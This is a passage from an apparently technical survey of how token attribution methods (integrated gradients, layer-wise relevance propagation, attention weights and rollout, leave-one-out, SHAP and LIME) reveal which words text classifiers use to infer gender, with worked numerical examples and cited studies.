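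Researchers need to know the score of whichever baseline they choose. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) reports that, at a length of 50 tokens, one model's output was 0.08 for an all-mask text and 0.69 for an all-padding text. Suppose a gender classifier trained mostly on letters about men gives an all-mask text a 69% probability of "male". The baseline score, measured as the log-odds of "female", is $\ln(0.31/0.69)\approx-0.8$. By completeness, the attributions for a letter that also scores −0.8 add up to zero, although the classifier labels the letter male. The attributions account only for the difference between the letter's score and the baseline's, so they leave out the classifier's general lean towards "male".

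Researchers also have to decide whether to differentiate the logit or the probability. If $p$ is the probability of "female", then

$$\nabla p=p(1-p)\,\nabla s$$

Differentiating the probability instead of the logit multiplies the gradient by $p(1-p)$. Within one text, this factor is the same for every token, so the choice can't change the ranking by gradient norm or gradient times input. It can change the ranking by integrated gradients, because the factor varies along the path. Bastings and colleagues saw this pattern in their tests. When researchers average over many texts, the choice matters for every method. The factor is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ but about 0.01 at $p=0.99$, so if they use probabilities, a text on which the classifier is undecided can count about 25 times as much as one on which it is nearly certain.

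The sign of an attribution also depends on which output score is differentiated. According to *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022), most studies use the score of the class the model predicts. A positive attribution then means that the token supports the predicted gender, which varies between texts. Before averaging across texts, researchers have to flip the signs in those predicted to be one of the two genders, or the attributions of gendered words will partly cancel out.

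Finally, encoders score tokens, so the scores of a word's pieces must be combined into a score for the whole word. Aghababaei and colleagues add up the pieces' scores ("unmotivated" was split into three), which preserves completeness. *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the highest score instead. If the pieces of a surname score 0.3, 0.2 and −0.4 towards "female", the sum is 0.1 and the maximum 0.3, so the surname looks nearly neutral when the scores are summed but clearly feminine when the maximum is used. Gradient norms are never negative, so adding them up tends to rank words with many pieces higher.

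### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network, dividing it among the neurons in each layer so that their shares, called relevance, add up to roughly the same total in every layer. In a linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2.

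*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted LRP to the transformer to measure the importance of attention heads, so it propagated relevance only as far as the heads. Ali and colleagues propagated it all the way to the tokens. They treat the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor as constants, which preserves total relevance where gradient times input alone does not. Their method requires only a few code changes before running ordinary gradient times input.

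A later variant, AttnLRP, splits relevance equally between any two quantities the network multiplies, such as an attention weight and a value, instead of holding the attention weights constant. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that AttnLRP was better than the earlier version at locating a verb's subject in the input of two BERT models. The plain gradient norm did about as well as AttnLRP on the smaller model but worse on the larger one.

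*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that, on BERT sentiment classifiers, the earlier version's scores matched the effect of removing each token better than AttnLRP's did. It also showed that the scores from AttnLRP's halving rule depend on how a programmer groups a multiplication. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, computing 2 × 3 first gives the inputs 2, 3 and 4 credit of 6, 6 and 12, while computing 3 × 4 first gives them 12, 6 and 6. Integrated gradients don't have this problem because they depend only on the function the network computes.

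*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) makes LRP work across architectures by running it on the record of operations that deep-learning software already keeps for computing gradients. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) extends LRP to also assign credit to token positions.

### From single texts to a word list

To decide which words to mask, researchers need a list for the whole corpus, so they combine the scores that each word received in different texts. These invented figures, with positive scores pointing to "female", show how much the method of combining matters:

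| Word | Scores | Sum | Mean | Mean absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2,000 × 0.01 | 20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| ballet | 40 × 0.30 | 12 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| doula | 1 × 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| husband | 60 × 0.50 and 60 × −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Summing each word's scores across biographies ranks "the" first. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) warns of this problem, since small noisy scores add up for frequent words. Averaging the scores instead ranks "doula" first because of a single biography. Requiring a minimum word frequency removes "doula" and leaves "ballet" at the top.

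In *Computational Analysis of Gender Depiction in the Comedias of Calderón* (2024), Keith, Rojas Castro and Padó trained a Spanish BERT model to predict the gender of 1,515 characters from their lines in 109 plays by the 17th-century playwright. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.83, against 0.38 for always answering "male". They masked characters' names and words that occurred in only one play, then averaged each token's integrated gradients. The masculine list included titles and military words (*Emperador*, *tropas*), and the feminine list included *amigas* (female friends) and adjectives with feminine endings, such as *cansada* (tired). But several of the 40 listed tokens were word fragments, and 27 occurred only once in the test texts, which shows why a minimum number of occurrences matters.

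The token with the highest masculine score was *nosotras*, the feminine form of "we". Keith and colleagues traced this to a female character in the training data whom the corpus mislabelled as male. The classifier still predicted female for seven of the eight test characters who say *nosotras*, so even a top-ranked token does not always determine the prediction.

In *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions*, Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2021) tested a more robust procedure on genres of web text. They trained a classifier 100 times on different random splits of the data. In each run they took the 20 highest-scoring words from every correctly classified text and averaged their scores. They then dropped words that occurred in five or fewer documents or were selected in too few runs (the threshold was 60%). For the genre of spoken texts, on which the classifiers did worst, no words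 remained. Repeated training would not have exposed the problem with *nosotras*, however, because a mislabelled text keeps its wrong label in every training set that includes it.

Researchers often group the resulting words by part of speech to reveal patterns. Alexander and colleagues list "calm", "young" and "medical" among the male adjectives in recommendation letters, but the differences are slight. The figure for "medical" is 0.619 for men and 0.610 for women. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) found that attribution methods differ in which word classes they rank highest, so a list full of nouns may reflect the method as much as the classifier.

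Averaging hides words like "husband" in the table. The word suggests that a biography is about a woman in "she lives in Leeds with her husband", but about a man in "a devoted husband and father". If both uses are equally common, the mean is zero, the same as for a word that the classifier ignores. *TopEx* (2023) aggregates absolute values, which would return "husband" to the table but not show which gender it indicates. Reporting how many of a word's scores point to each gender, and averaging them separately for each kind of context, such as "her husband" and "husband and father", is more informative. Someone choosing words to mask would then see that "husband" carries gender information in both uses, and that they would have left it in the text if they had chosen words by mean score.

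## Do attention weights show which tokens a classifier uses?

An encoder computes attention weights whenever it processes a text, so anyone with access to the model can inspect them without computing gradients or training a probe. The weights a token assigns add up to one, and researchers have disputed since 2019 whether a weight of 0.3 on "she" can be read as 30% of the reason for a prediction. The dispute matters for gender because the original Bias in Bios study used attention to find gendered words in scrubbed biographies.

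### Reading importance from the [CLS] token

The smaller BERT has twelve attention heads in each of its twelve layers, and every head computes its own weight $\alpha_{ij}$ for how much token $i$ draws on token $j$. That makes 144 weights for each pair of tokens. To get one score per token, researchers usually take the last layer's weights for the [CLS] token, whose final vector feeds the output layer, and average them over the $H$ heads:

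$$s_j=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha^{(h)}_{\mathrm{CLS},\,j}$$

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, applied this method to a BERT model that distinguishes surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. The dataset kept only a tenth of the female surgeons and male physicians, so gender was a strong clue to occupation. Six of the ten highest-scoring tokens were pronouns or titles, such as "she" and "ms.". The other four were "reviews", "been", "favorite" and "practices". Attention scores can evidently identify gendered words when the training data make a model depend on them, but the scores don't show whether "been" is a real cue or noise. He, Majumder and McAuley (2021), in *Detect and Perturb*, used the same kind of score to choose words for a rewriting system to replace.

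Like gradient norms, attention weights are never negative, so they don't show which gender a token indicates. Wang and colleagues gave every token in a text the sign of the predicted class. In a gender classifier, "beard" would then count as feminine in any biography the classifier labels female.

### What the weight leaves out

An attention head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, which differ in length. If $f(x_j)$ is token $j$'s value vector after the head's final matrix multiplication, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$, the head's output for token $i$ is $\sum_j\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)$. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) therefore proposed measuring a token's contribution by the length of its weighted vector, $\lVert\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\rVert$. Suppose a full stop has a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length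 0.2, while "she" has a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 4. The full stop contributes 0.12 and "she" contributes 0.4, although the full stop has six times the weight.

In pretrained BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues found that commas, full stops and special tokens such as [CLS] got large attention weights but generally contributed little. Frequent words also tended to have shorter vectors. A word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. Raw attention weights therefore tend to overstate the contribution of common words.

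A second problem is that the last layer's weights apply to positions rather than words. A high weight on "surgeon" may reflect information from "she" that reached that position in an earlier layer.

Residual connections cause the opposite error. Each layer adds the output of attention to the token's existing vector. The [CLS] vector could receive the subject's gender from "she" in layer 6 and retain it through layer 12, the last layer, where its attention goes mostly to punctuation. The last layer's weights would then not show that the classifier used the pronoun.

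Finally, the weights don't reflect what happens after attention. A token may add a long vector to [CLS] in a direction that doesn't affect the gender score. Gradient-weighted attention addresses this by multiplying each weight by the slope of the output score with respect to that weight. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) applies this method to the last layer, so the results don't trace information back through earlier layers. Averaging over heads also treats all heads as equally important, but *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which the heads with the highest average weights were not necessarily the most important for the task.

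### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to account for mixing in earlier layers. It averages the heads in each layer into one matrix $A_l$, mixes this equally with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the results for all $L$ layers:

$$R=\hat A_L\,\hat A_{L-1}\cdots\hat A_1,\qquad \hat A_l=\tfrac12A_l+\tfrac12I$$

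The [CLS] row of $R$ contains the scores for the input tokens. In the first layer of an example two-layer model, "surgeon" gives "she" a weight of 0.8 and itself 0.2, while "she" and [CLS] attend only to themselves. In the second layer, [CLS] gives "surgeon" 0.9 and "she" 0.1. The last layer's weights suggest that "surgeon" matters nine times as much as "she". Under rollout, "surgeon" scores 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 and "she" scores 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.23, so the two are nearly equal.

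Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer encoder that predicts whether a sentence's missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each token in turn with an "unknown word" token and measured how much the prediction changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the last layer's raw attention and 0.71 with rollout. Rollout's advantage nearly disappeared when they tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on sentiment and used gradients for the comparison instead. There, the correlation was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. The DistilBERT result is probably the better guide for gender classifiers because DistilBERT is much closer to the encoders used in gender research, but it comes from only 100 texts.

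Rollout's assumption that attention and the residual connection contribute equally is also unrealistic. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) extended the norm-based measure to include the residual connection and LayerNorm, then calculated how much of a token's new vector comes from other tokens in an average layer of BERT. The share was 97.1% using raw attention weights, 48.6% using rollout and only 18.8% using the extended measure. If these shares compounded across twelve layers, a token's position would retain about 8% of its original content under the extended measure, compared with 0.03% under rollout. Rollout therefore makes the tokens look far more mixed than they are. Even the extended measure leaves out the feed-forward network in each layer.

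Rollout's scores can be hard to interpret. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) compares methods on a sentiment classifier, where rollout frequently highlighted [CLS], punctuation and stopwords (very common words such as "the"), while integrated gradients highlighted words that express sentiment. This complicates gender research because "she" and "he" are also stopwords. A high rollout score for "she" could mean that the classifier uses the word, or just that rollout tends to give stopwords high scores.

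### Gender proxies in scrubbed biographies

De-Arteaga and colleagues used a simpler network than BERT. A recurrent layer processes the biography in both directions and gives each token a hidden state $h_t$. The network then represents the biography as a weighted sum $\sum_t\alpha_th_t$, where $\alpha_t$ is the token's attention weight. There is only one set of attention weights, so they don't need to be combined across heads and layers.

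One study trained a gender classifier on scrubbed biographies, then added up the attention each word received across the test texts. Over repeated runs, the words with the highest totals were consistently "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female", in that order. Scrubbing had left all of these in, so the analysis mainly exposed gaps in the list of deleted words, not subtle differences in how men and women describe their work. Because the ranking used sums, a rare cue could hardly have reached the top even if the classifier relied on it heavily.

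Among the classifiers that predict occupation, the one trained without explicit gender words gave "women" more attention than the one trained with them, in all 28 occupations. The shift was smaller for "wife" and "husband". De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that the classifier probably uses such words as proxies for gender when pronouns are missing. When they tested both classifiers on biographies with the pronouns left in, the one trained without "she" gave the word much more attention than the other did. They attribute this to the pretrained word vectors, which let a network respond to words that were absent from its training texts. An employer who removes gender words only from the training data may therefore have a model that still responds to pronouns in real applications.

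The results fit the proxy explanation, but the weights could also have risen because attention weights add up to one in every text. If pronouns and names took 20% of the attention and scrubbing removed them, every remaining word's weight would rise by a quarter even if the classifier treated those words exactly as before. A comparison with words unrelated to gender would show whether the weight of "women" rose by a larger proportion than theirs. The smaller shift for "wife" and "husband" fits both explanations, because words that start with less attention would also gain less from this rescaling.

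Because the classifier has a recurrent layer, the hidden state at "women" also reflects the surrounding words. High attention there might be a response to "women's health", which is informative about occupation regardless of the subject's gender. Attention to "women" also doesn't imply unequal treatment, since the classifier attended to the word even in occupations where it recognised men and women about equally well. Deleting "women" and checking whether the predictions changed would have been more direct evidence, but De-Arteaga and colleagues did not report such a test.

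### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested recurrent networks of almost the same design on sentiment, news, medical notes and other tasks. They argued that if attention explains predictions, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing it should change the output.

Attention and gradients agreed only weakly in the text classifiers, with average rank correlations (Kendall's τ, where 1 is perfect agreement) from 0.08 to 0.47. Replacing the recurrent layer with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately raised the correlations to between 0.65 and 0.81. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from mixing information between words before attention is applied, which BERT also does across its successive layers.

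Jain and Wallace then kept the hidden states fixed and shuffled the attention weights, which often barely changed the prediction. They also searched for very different weights that would change the prediction by no more than 0.01, and often found them. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", but the output was the same. Shuffling had a large effect mainly on medical notes that the network classified as showing diabetes, where a few words are decisive. Biographies with pronouns probably resemble those notes. Scrubbed biographies instead contain many weak cues, which are the hardest for researchers to find without help, and attention may be least reliable there.

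Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the alternative weights. The network had learned its original attention weights together with its other parts, while no trained model had produced the alternatives. Choosing new weights separately for each text also gives a lot of freedom, since the average film review has 179 tokens to weight and the output is one number. In their view, attention offers an explanation, but not necessarily the only one.

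They trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions while attending to different words. This worked, though the attention patterns diverged less than Jain and Wallace's had. They then tested whether the alternative weights were as informative as the originals, by using each set as fixed weights in a simple network that sees every word without its context. These are the resulting F1 scores:

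| Fixed weights | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes | Film-review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the imitating network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights beat equal weights on every task, and clearly beat the alternative weights on all but the anaemia notes. Learned attention therefore tends to mark words that are useful for the task, which makes it more likely that "women" and "husband" help to predict gender. But a particular classifier may not have relied on a word that is useful in general, and Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that the imitating networks are a reason for caution when looking for one true, faithful explanation of a prediction.

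Much of the disagreement is about what an explanation has to do. A plausible explanation makes sense to a person, while a faithful one reflects what the model relied on. The survey *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which human judges largely agreed on whether the three most-attended words were relevant to a prediction. Plausibility is not enough for choosing which words to mask, and it may mislead, because people readily accept a list of gendered words as the explanation. The absence of gendered words among the most-attended words doesn't show that the model ignores them either, since a model can be trained to show little attention to them while still relying on them.

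### Where the debate stands

Researchers still disagree about whether attention weights show which tokens a classifier uses. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that the formal case against attention is mistaken. But they defend "efficient attention", a version that isolates the components that affect the output, so their result doesn't justify using the raw weights as explanations. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the question contested.

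There is more agreement about practice. Sarpong and Commey consider attention alone insufficient and list rollout and relevance propagation as the standard alternatives for transformers. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* argues that looking at weights without intervening in the model cannot establish causality. Researchers who use attention as an explanation may accept that it needs checking. For instance, *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses attention to find the sentences in a legal case that led a model to predict a statute, then removes the most-attended sentences to see whether the prediction changes.

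## What does removing or masking a token reveal?

Token ablation tests a word's influence by removing it from the text, running the classifier again and recording how the prediction changes. This needs no gradients or attention weights, so it works with any classifier whose output researchers can see. But there is no neutral way to remove a word, and the result also depends on which other words are left.

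### Leave-one-out scores

The simplest version, leave-one-out ablation, removes one token at a time. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) proposed this kind of test for neural language models, erasing words, phrases or parts of the model's internal vectors. If $f(x)$ is a gender classifier's probability of "female" for a text $x$, and $x_{-i}$ is the text without token $i$, the token's score is

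$$a_i=f(x)-f(x_{-i})$$

A positive score means the token pushed the prediction towards "female". Some studies use log-odds instead of probabilities. A text of $n$ tokens takes $n$ extra runs, so the median biography in Bias in Bios takes 72.

Researchers can fill the gap in several ways. Suppose a classifier gives "She is a surgeon in Leeds" a 0.90 probability of "female" (all the numbers here are invented):

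| Replacement for "She" | New text | Probability of "female" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | is a surgeon in Leeds | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Mask token | ___ is a surgeon in Leeds | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Neutral wording | This person is a surgeon in Leeds | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Opposite-gender word | He is a surgeon in Leeds | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| Language-model samples | "He" 70% of the time, "She" 30% | 0.33 | 0.57 |

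The scores differ because they measure different things. Deletion shows how the classifier treats a shorter and possibly ungrammatical text. A mask token keeps the word's place and marks that something is missing. Neutral wording keeps the statement but removes the gender, which is closest to what a careful editor would do to a résumé. *Text Style Transfer for Bias Mitigation using Masked Language Modeling* (Tokpo and Calders, 2022) describes a system that automates this kind of edit and is meant to turn "mothers" into "parents", for example.

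Replacing a word with its opposite-gender counterpart produces the largest score because it removes evidence for "female" and adds evidence for "male". This works for explicit gender words, but "ballet" has no opposite. Swapping a single pronoun can also make a text contradict itself, so it makes more sense to swap all the explicit gender words together.

The last row of the table follows Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*. They let BERT propose words $w$ for the gap and average the classifier's output over them, weighted by how likely BERT considers each one:

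$$f(x_{-i})=\sum_{w}p(w\mid x_{-i})\,f(x_{-i},w)$$

BERT has about 30,000 candidates for every gap, so they skip those with a likelihood below 0.00001.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) object in *Double Trouble* that this method scores predictable words near zero however the classifier uses them. In a film review with the phrase "stepping stone", BERT gave "stepping" a likelihood of 98%, so the average hardly differed from the original prediction. The word's score stayed near zero even when they randomised the classifier's output layer. In a biography with several pronouns, BERT would likewise restore a missing "she" almost every time. If researchers removed all the pronouns, BERT would have to guess from the remaining words, and might well write "she" for a nurse and "he" for a mechanic.

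This is a serious flaw in a measure of what the classifier uses. But the low score is still useful for choosing which words to mask, because masking a word hides little if a language model can restore it from the context.

### When one word backs up another

Leave-one-out can miss a cue completely if the text contains it twice. Suppose a biography contains both "she" and "her", and a classifier gives it a 0.95 probability of "female" if either word is visible and 0.50 if both are masked. Masking either word alone leaves the probability at 0.95, so each word scores 0, although together they account for the entire difference of 0.45.

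Masking words in pairs would expose this, but a text of 72 tokens has 2,556 pairs and 59,640 triples. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) tests a search for the masking order that hurts the prediction fastest. A more common solution is the Shapley value, from game theory. It starts with all the words masked, reveals them one at a time, and credits each word with the change it causes in the prediction. It then averages each word's credit over all possible orders.

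The example has two possible orders. If "she" comes first, it raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.95, a contribution of 0.45, and "her" then adds nothing. If "her" comes first, the contributions are reversed. Each word's average contribution is therefore 0.225, and the two averages add up to 0.45.

Leave-one-out makes the opposite error with words that matter only in combination. If "old bag" raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.80 but neither word does so alone, removing either one lowers the probability by 0.30. The two scores add up to 0.60, twice the real effect, while the Shapley value gives each word 0.15.

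Shapley values can also understate a repeated word's importance because they split the credit among its occurrences. If a biography contains nine interchangeable pronouns instead of two, each gets only 0.05, and a single "ballerina" with 0.06 ranks above each of them. Adding up the values of a word's occurrences within each text avoids this.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values for a model's inputs. Let $v(S)$ be the prediction when only the tokens in the set $S$ are present. The value of token $i$ in a text with $n$ tokens is

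$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The sum runs over every set of tokens that doesn't include $i$, and the fraction is the share of token orderings in which exactly those tokens come before $i$. The values add up to the difference between the actual prediction and the prediction with no tokens present. Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only way to divide this total that gives absent features no credit and never lowers a feature's score when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

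An exact calculation needs a prediction for every subset of the tokens, and a text of 72 tokens has about $4.7\times10^{21}$. SHAP therefore works with a sample. One approach draws random orders. Another, Kernel SHAP, runs the classifier on a sample of masked versions of the text and fits a linear model to the results, giving each version the weight

$$\pi(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

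This favours versions that are nearly complete or nearly empty, and with all the subsets included, the coefficients equal the Shapley values.

Shapley value estimates are unstable when they use too few samples. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* that changing the random seed often left little overlap between the top-ranked words, especially in longer texts. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which presents the same work, shows two Kernel SHAP runs producing different results for one restaurant review, although each used 200 samples. Yang and colleagues propose training a second model to predict the Shapley values directly, which is up to 60 times faster and gives the same answer every time. The computation required is a practical limit for large models. Alexander and colleagues computed SHAP values for Llama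 2 on only 100 of their 8,992 recommendation letters.

Grouping tokens reduces the computation. Treating each sentence of a six-sentence biography as one unit leaves only 64 subsets. But grouping also changes the values, even when the text and the classifier stay the same. Suppose "she", "her" and "husband" are each enough to produce an output of 0.95. Treated separately, each word gets a value of 0.15. If the two pronouns form one unit, that unit and "husband" each get 0.225.

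SHAP values also depend on what "absent" means. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the classifier's average prediction over all inputs that contain the tokens in $S$. That average is hard to compute, so software usually makes simplifying assumptions, such as that words occur independently, or replaces the missing tokens with a fixed filler. For text, the filler is often the mask token, and *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021) describes SHAP in terms of masking. In its example, masking "baseball" may drastically change the predicted gender for one résumé and leave it unchanged for another.

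The masking and averaging definitions can give different answers about whether a classifier uses a word. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a biography contains "she" and 0 otherwise. Half of all biographies contain "she", but 90% of those with "ballet" do. For a biography with both words, masking gives "she" a value of 1 and "ballet" a value of 0, which matches how the classifier works. Under the averaging definition, knowing only that the biography contains "ballet" raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 0.9. "Ballet" then gets a value of 0.2 and "she" gets 0.3, so a word list based on averaging can include words that the classifier ignores but that correlate with words it uses.

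### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, which also fits a linear model to the predictions for versions of a text with words randomly removed. LIME removes a random number of words each time, about half on average, and gives more weight to versions that resemble the original. The linear model keeps only a limited number of words, and their coefficients are the scores. Each feature is the presence or absence of a word, so LIME can remove every "she" together. This solves the problem of the nine pronouns when they are the same word, but not when the text alternates between "she" and "her".

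In the redundancy example, LIME's scores depend on how much weight it gives each of the four versions of the text. If all four count equally, "she" and "her" each get 0.225, the same as their Shapley values. If the versions with one word missing count half as much as the original, and the version with both missing counts a tenth as much, each word gets only 0.09. Fitting only the original and the versions with one word missing would give each word 0, as leave-one-out does. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for choosing such weights by rule of thumb.

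Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a straight-line fit can also be poor if the classifier is very non-linear near the text being explained. They suggest measuring how well the line fits and reporting that with the scores. They considered LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users shouldn't overlook the uncertainty in its explanations.

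### How classifiers react to damaged text

A biography with half its words masked is out of distribution, or unlike the texts the classifier was trained on. As in the fixed-classifier test, a changed prediction may reflect this damage rather than the loss of a cue. Kim and colleagues describe a sentiment classifier that rated "It's also, clearly, great fun" as positive with a probability of 0.979. The probability fell to 0.890 when they replaced the second comma with BERT's padding token, which would suggest that the comma was evidence of a good review, but only to 0.977 when they replaced it with the word "a".

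Removing words can also leave a prediction unchanged when it ought to change. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from a model's input while its answer stayed the same. Often only one or two words remained. One model answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" correctly from a paragraph of text, and it still did so when the question was cut to "did", with its confidence rising from 0.78 to 0.91. People's scores on questions shortened this way fell from 81 to 32. These models were older than BERT, but a gender classifier with the same fault might remain 90% sure of "female" when only "Leeds" was left. Nearly every word would then seem unimportant.

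If someone changes only the words in a text and the prediction changes, then the words caused the change, whatever the text looks like. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept this for any particular trained model in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. But they object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, while after ordinary fine-tuning, a model's output on mask tokens depends heavily on its random starting weights and training settings. Two gender classifiers could make identical predictions on real biographies and still produce different word scores, because one outputs 0.3 for a blank text and the other outputs 0.7.

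Masking sometimes pushes predictions towards one class. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) studies this effect, called missingness bias. Researchers measure it by masking words at random and using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare how often the classifier predicts each class before and after. If a classifier labels 50% of intact biographies male but 80% of the masked ones, the divergence is $0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5}\approx0.19$, where 0 means no shift. Masking almost any word would then tend to make the text look more male to the classifier, so neutral words would appear feminine.

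This measure is easiest to interpret when the data are balanced. If 69% of the texts are about men, a sensible classifier should label more of them male as the evidence disappears, and all of them once no evidence is left. The measure would count that shift as bias.

How much this matters depends on how many words are missing. On three tasks, Pham and colleagues found that deleting one token lowered BERT classifiers' accuracy by 1 to 5 points, while LIME's samples lowered it by 16 to 26. Some of the larger drop must come from a real loss of information. Still, leave-one-out stays close to real texts but misses cues that can substitute for each other. SHAP and LIME can find those cues, but only by giving the classifier texts it was never meant to handle.

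### Remedies

One remedy is to choose a less damaging replacement. Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and compared five replacements by how much accuracy BERT and RoBERTa lost. Using the mask token and hiding the tokens from self-attention both worked well. Replacing embeddings with zeros was up to 10 points worse than the mask token in one comparison, and averaging over a language model's suggestions was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

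Pham and colleagues also found no evidence that language-model replacements improve on plain deletion when only one word is missing. The replacements did help LIME a little. When the researchers deleted the words LIME ranked highest and retrained the classifier, its accuracy fell slightly further if LIME had used BERT's replacements. But the resulting explanations were no closer to the words people had highlighted.

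Masking works better when the classifier has also been trained on masked text. Hase and colleagues added a heavily masked copy of every training text. Accuracy on unmasked texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but accuracy on masked texts rose by as much as 22.9 points, and the choice of replacement made almost no difference. Madsen and colleagues masked half of the texts in each training batch, at random rates between 0% and 100%. Their RoBERTa models lost no accuracy on 16 datasets, though they needed up to about twice as much training. On completely masked texts, the models trained with masking matched the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. Ordinary models did worse than this baseline, even though it should be easy to match.

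With these models, Madsen and colleagues found leave-one-out and their search procedure more faithful than gradient-based methods. However, they tested faithfulness by masking the highest-ranked tokens and measuring how far performance fell, which favours methods that work by masking. Pham and colleagues had earlier found a similar problem, with deletion-based tests favouring methods that delete tokens and BERT-based tests favouring methods that use BERT to replace them.

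A classifier trained on randomly masked biographies often receives texts without any pronouns, so it has to learn weaker gender cues, such as "husband" or "ballet", that a classifier trained on intact biographies does not need. Its word scores can show which words a classifier could exploit, but may not reflect what an employer's existing system uses.

For classifiers that can't be retrained, Sridhar and colleagues fit a small linear correction to the outputs, so that predictions on masked texts better match those on the intact texts. With two classes, the correction has six parameters for each masking rate. In their tests on medical data, including exam questions answered by Llama 3.1, it was competitive with retraining and often better. Applied to a single gender score, the correction only shifts and rescales it, so it wouldn't change which words rank highest under leave-one-out, where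 every version of the text lacks exactly one word. It could change the rankings from SHAP and LIME, which combine versions with different numbers of missing words.

### Counting flipped predictions

Some studies report how often masking a word flips the predicted gender. Flip counts are easy to understand, but they depend on how close each text is to the decision boundary, where the classifier assigns both genders a probability of 0.5.

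Suppose "ballet" adds 3 to the log-odds of "female" in 40 biographies, all of which the classifier labels female with a probability of 0.99. Masking "ballet" lowers the probability to 0.83, so no labels flip. "Support" adds only 0.1, but it occurs in 2,000 biographies, and 60 of these are so close to the decision boundary that masking it flips the label. Counting flips therefore ranks "support" above "ballet", although "ballet" changes the log-odds 30 times as much wherever it occurs.

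How often masking a word flips the prediction therefore depends heavily on the choice of texts. In intact biographies, masking one "she" will rarely flip the prediction, because other pronouns keep it far from the decision boundary. After scrubbing, many more texts are close to the boundary, and masking even weak cues produces flips. Alexander and colleagues counted flips only in letters that one classifier labelled correctly and another, retrained after further masking, labelled incorrectly. This selection probably favours borderline cases.

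Missingness bias can also produce flips, mostly in one direction. A useful check is to mask random words about as common as the suspect word and count those flips too. The average change in log-odds per text better measures how strongly a classifier responds to a word, while the flip count is the number of labels that masking the word would change in that particular set of texts.

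## How well do attribution methods recover cues known to be in use?

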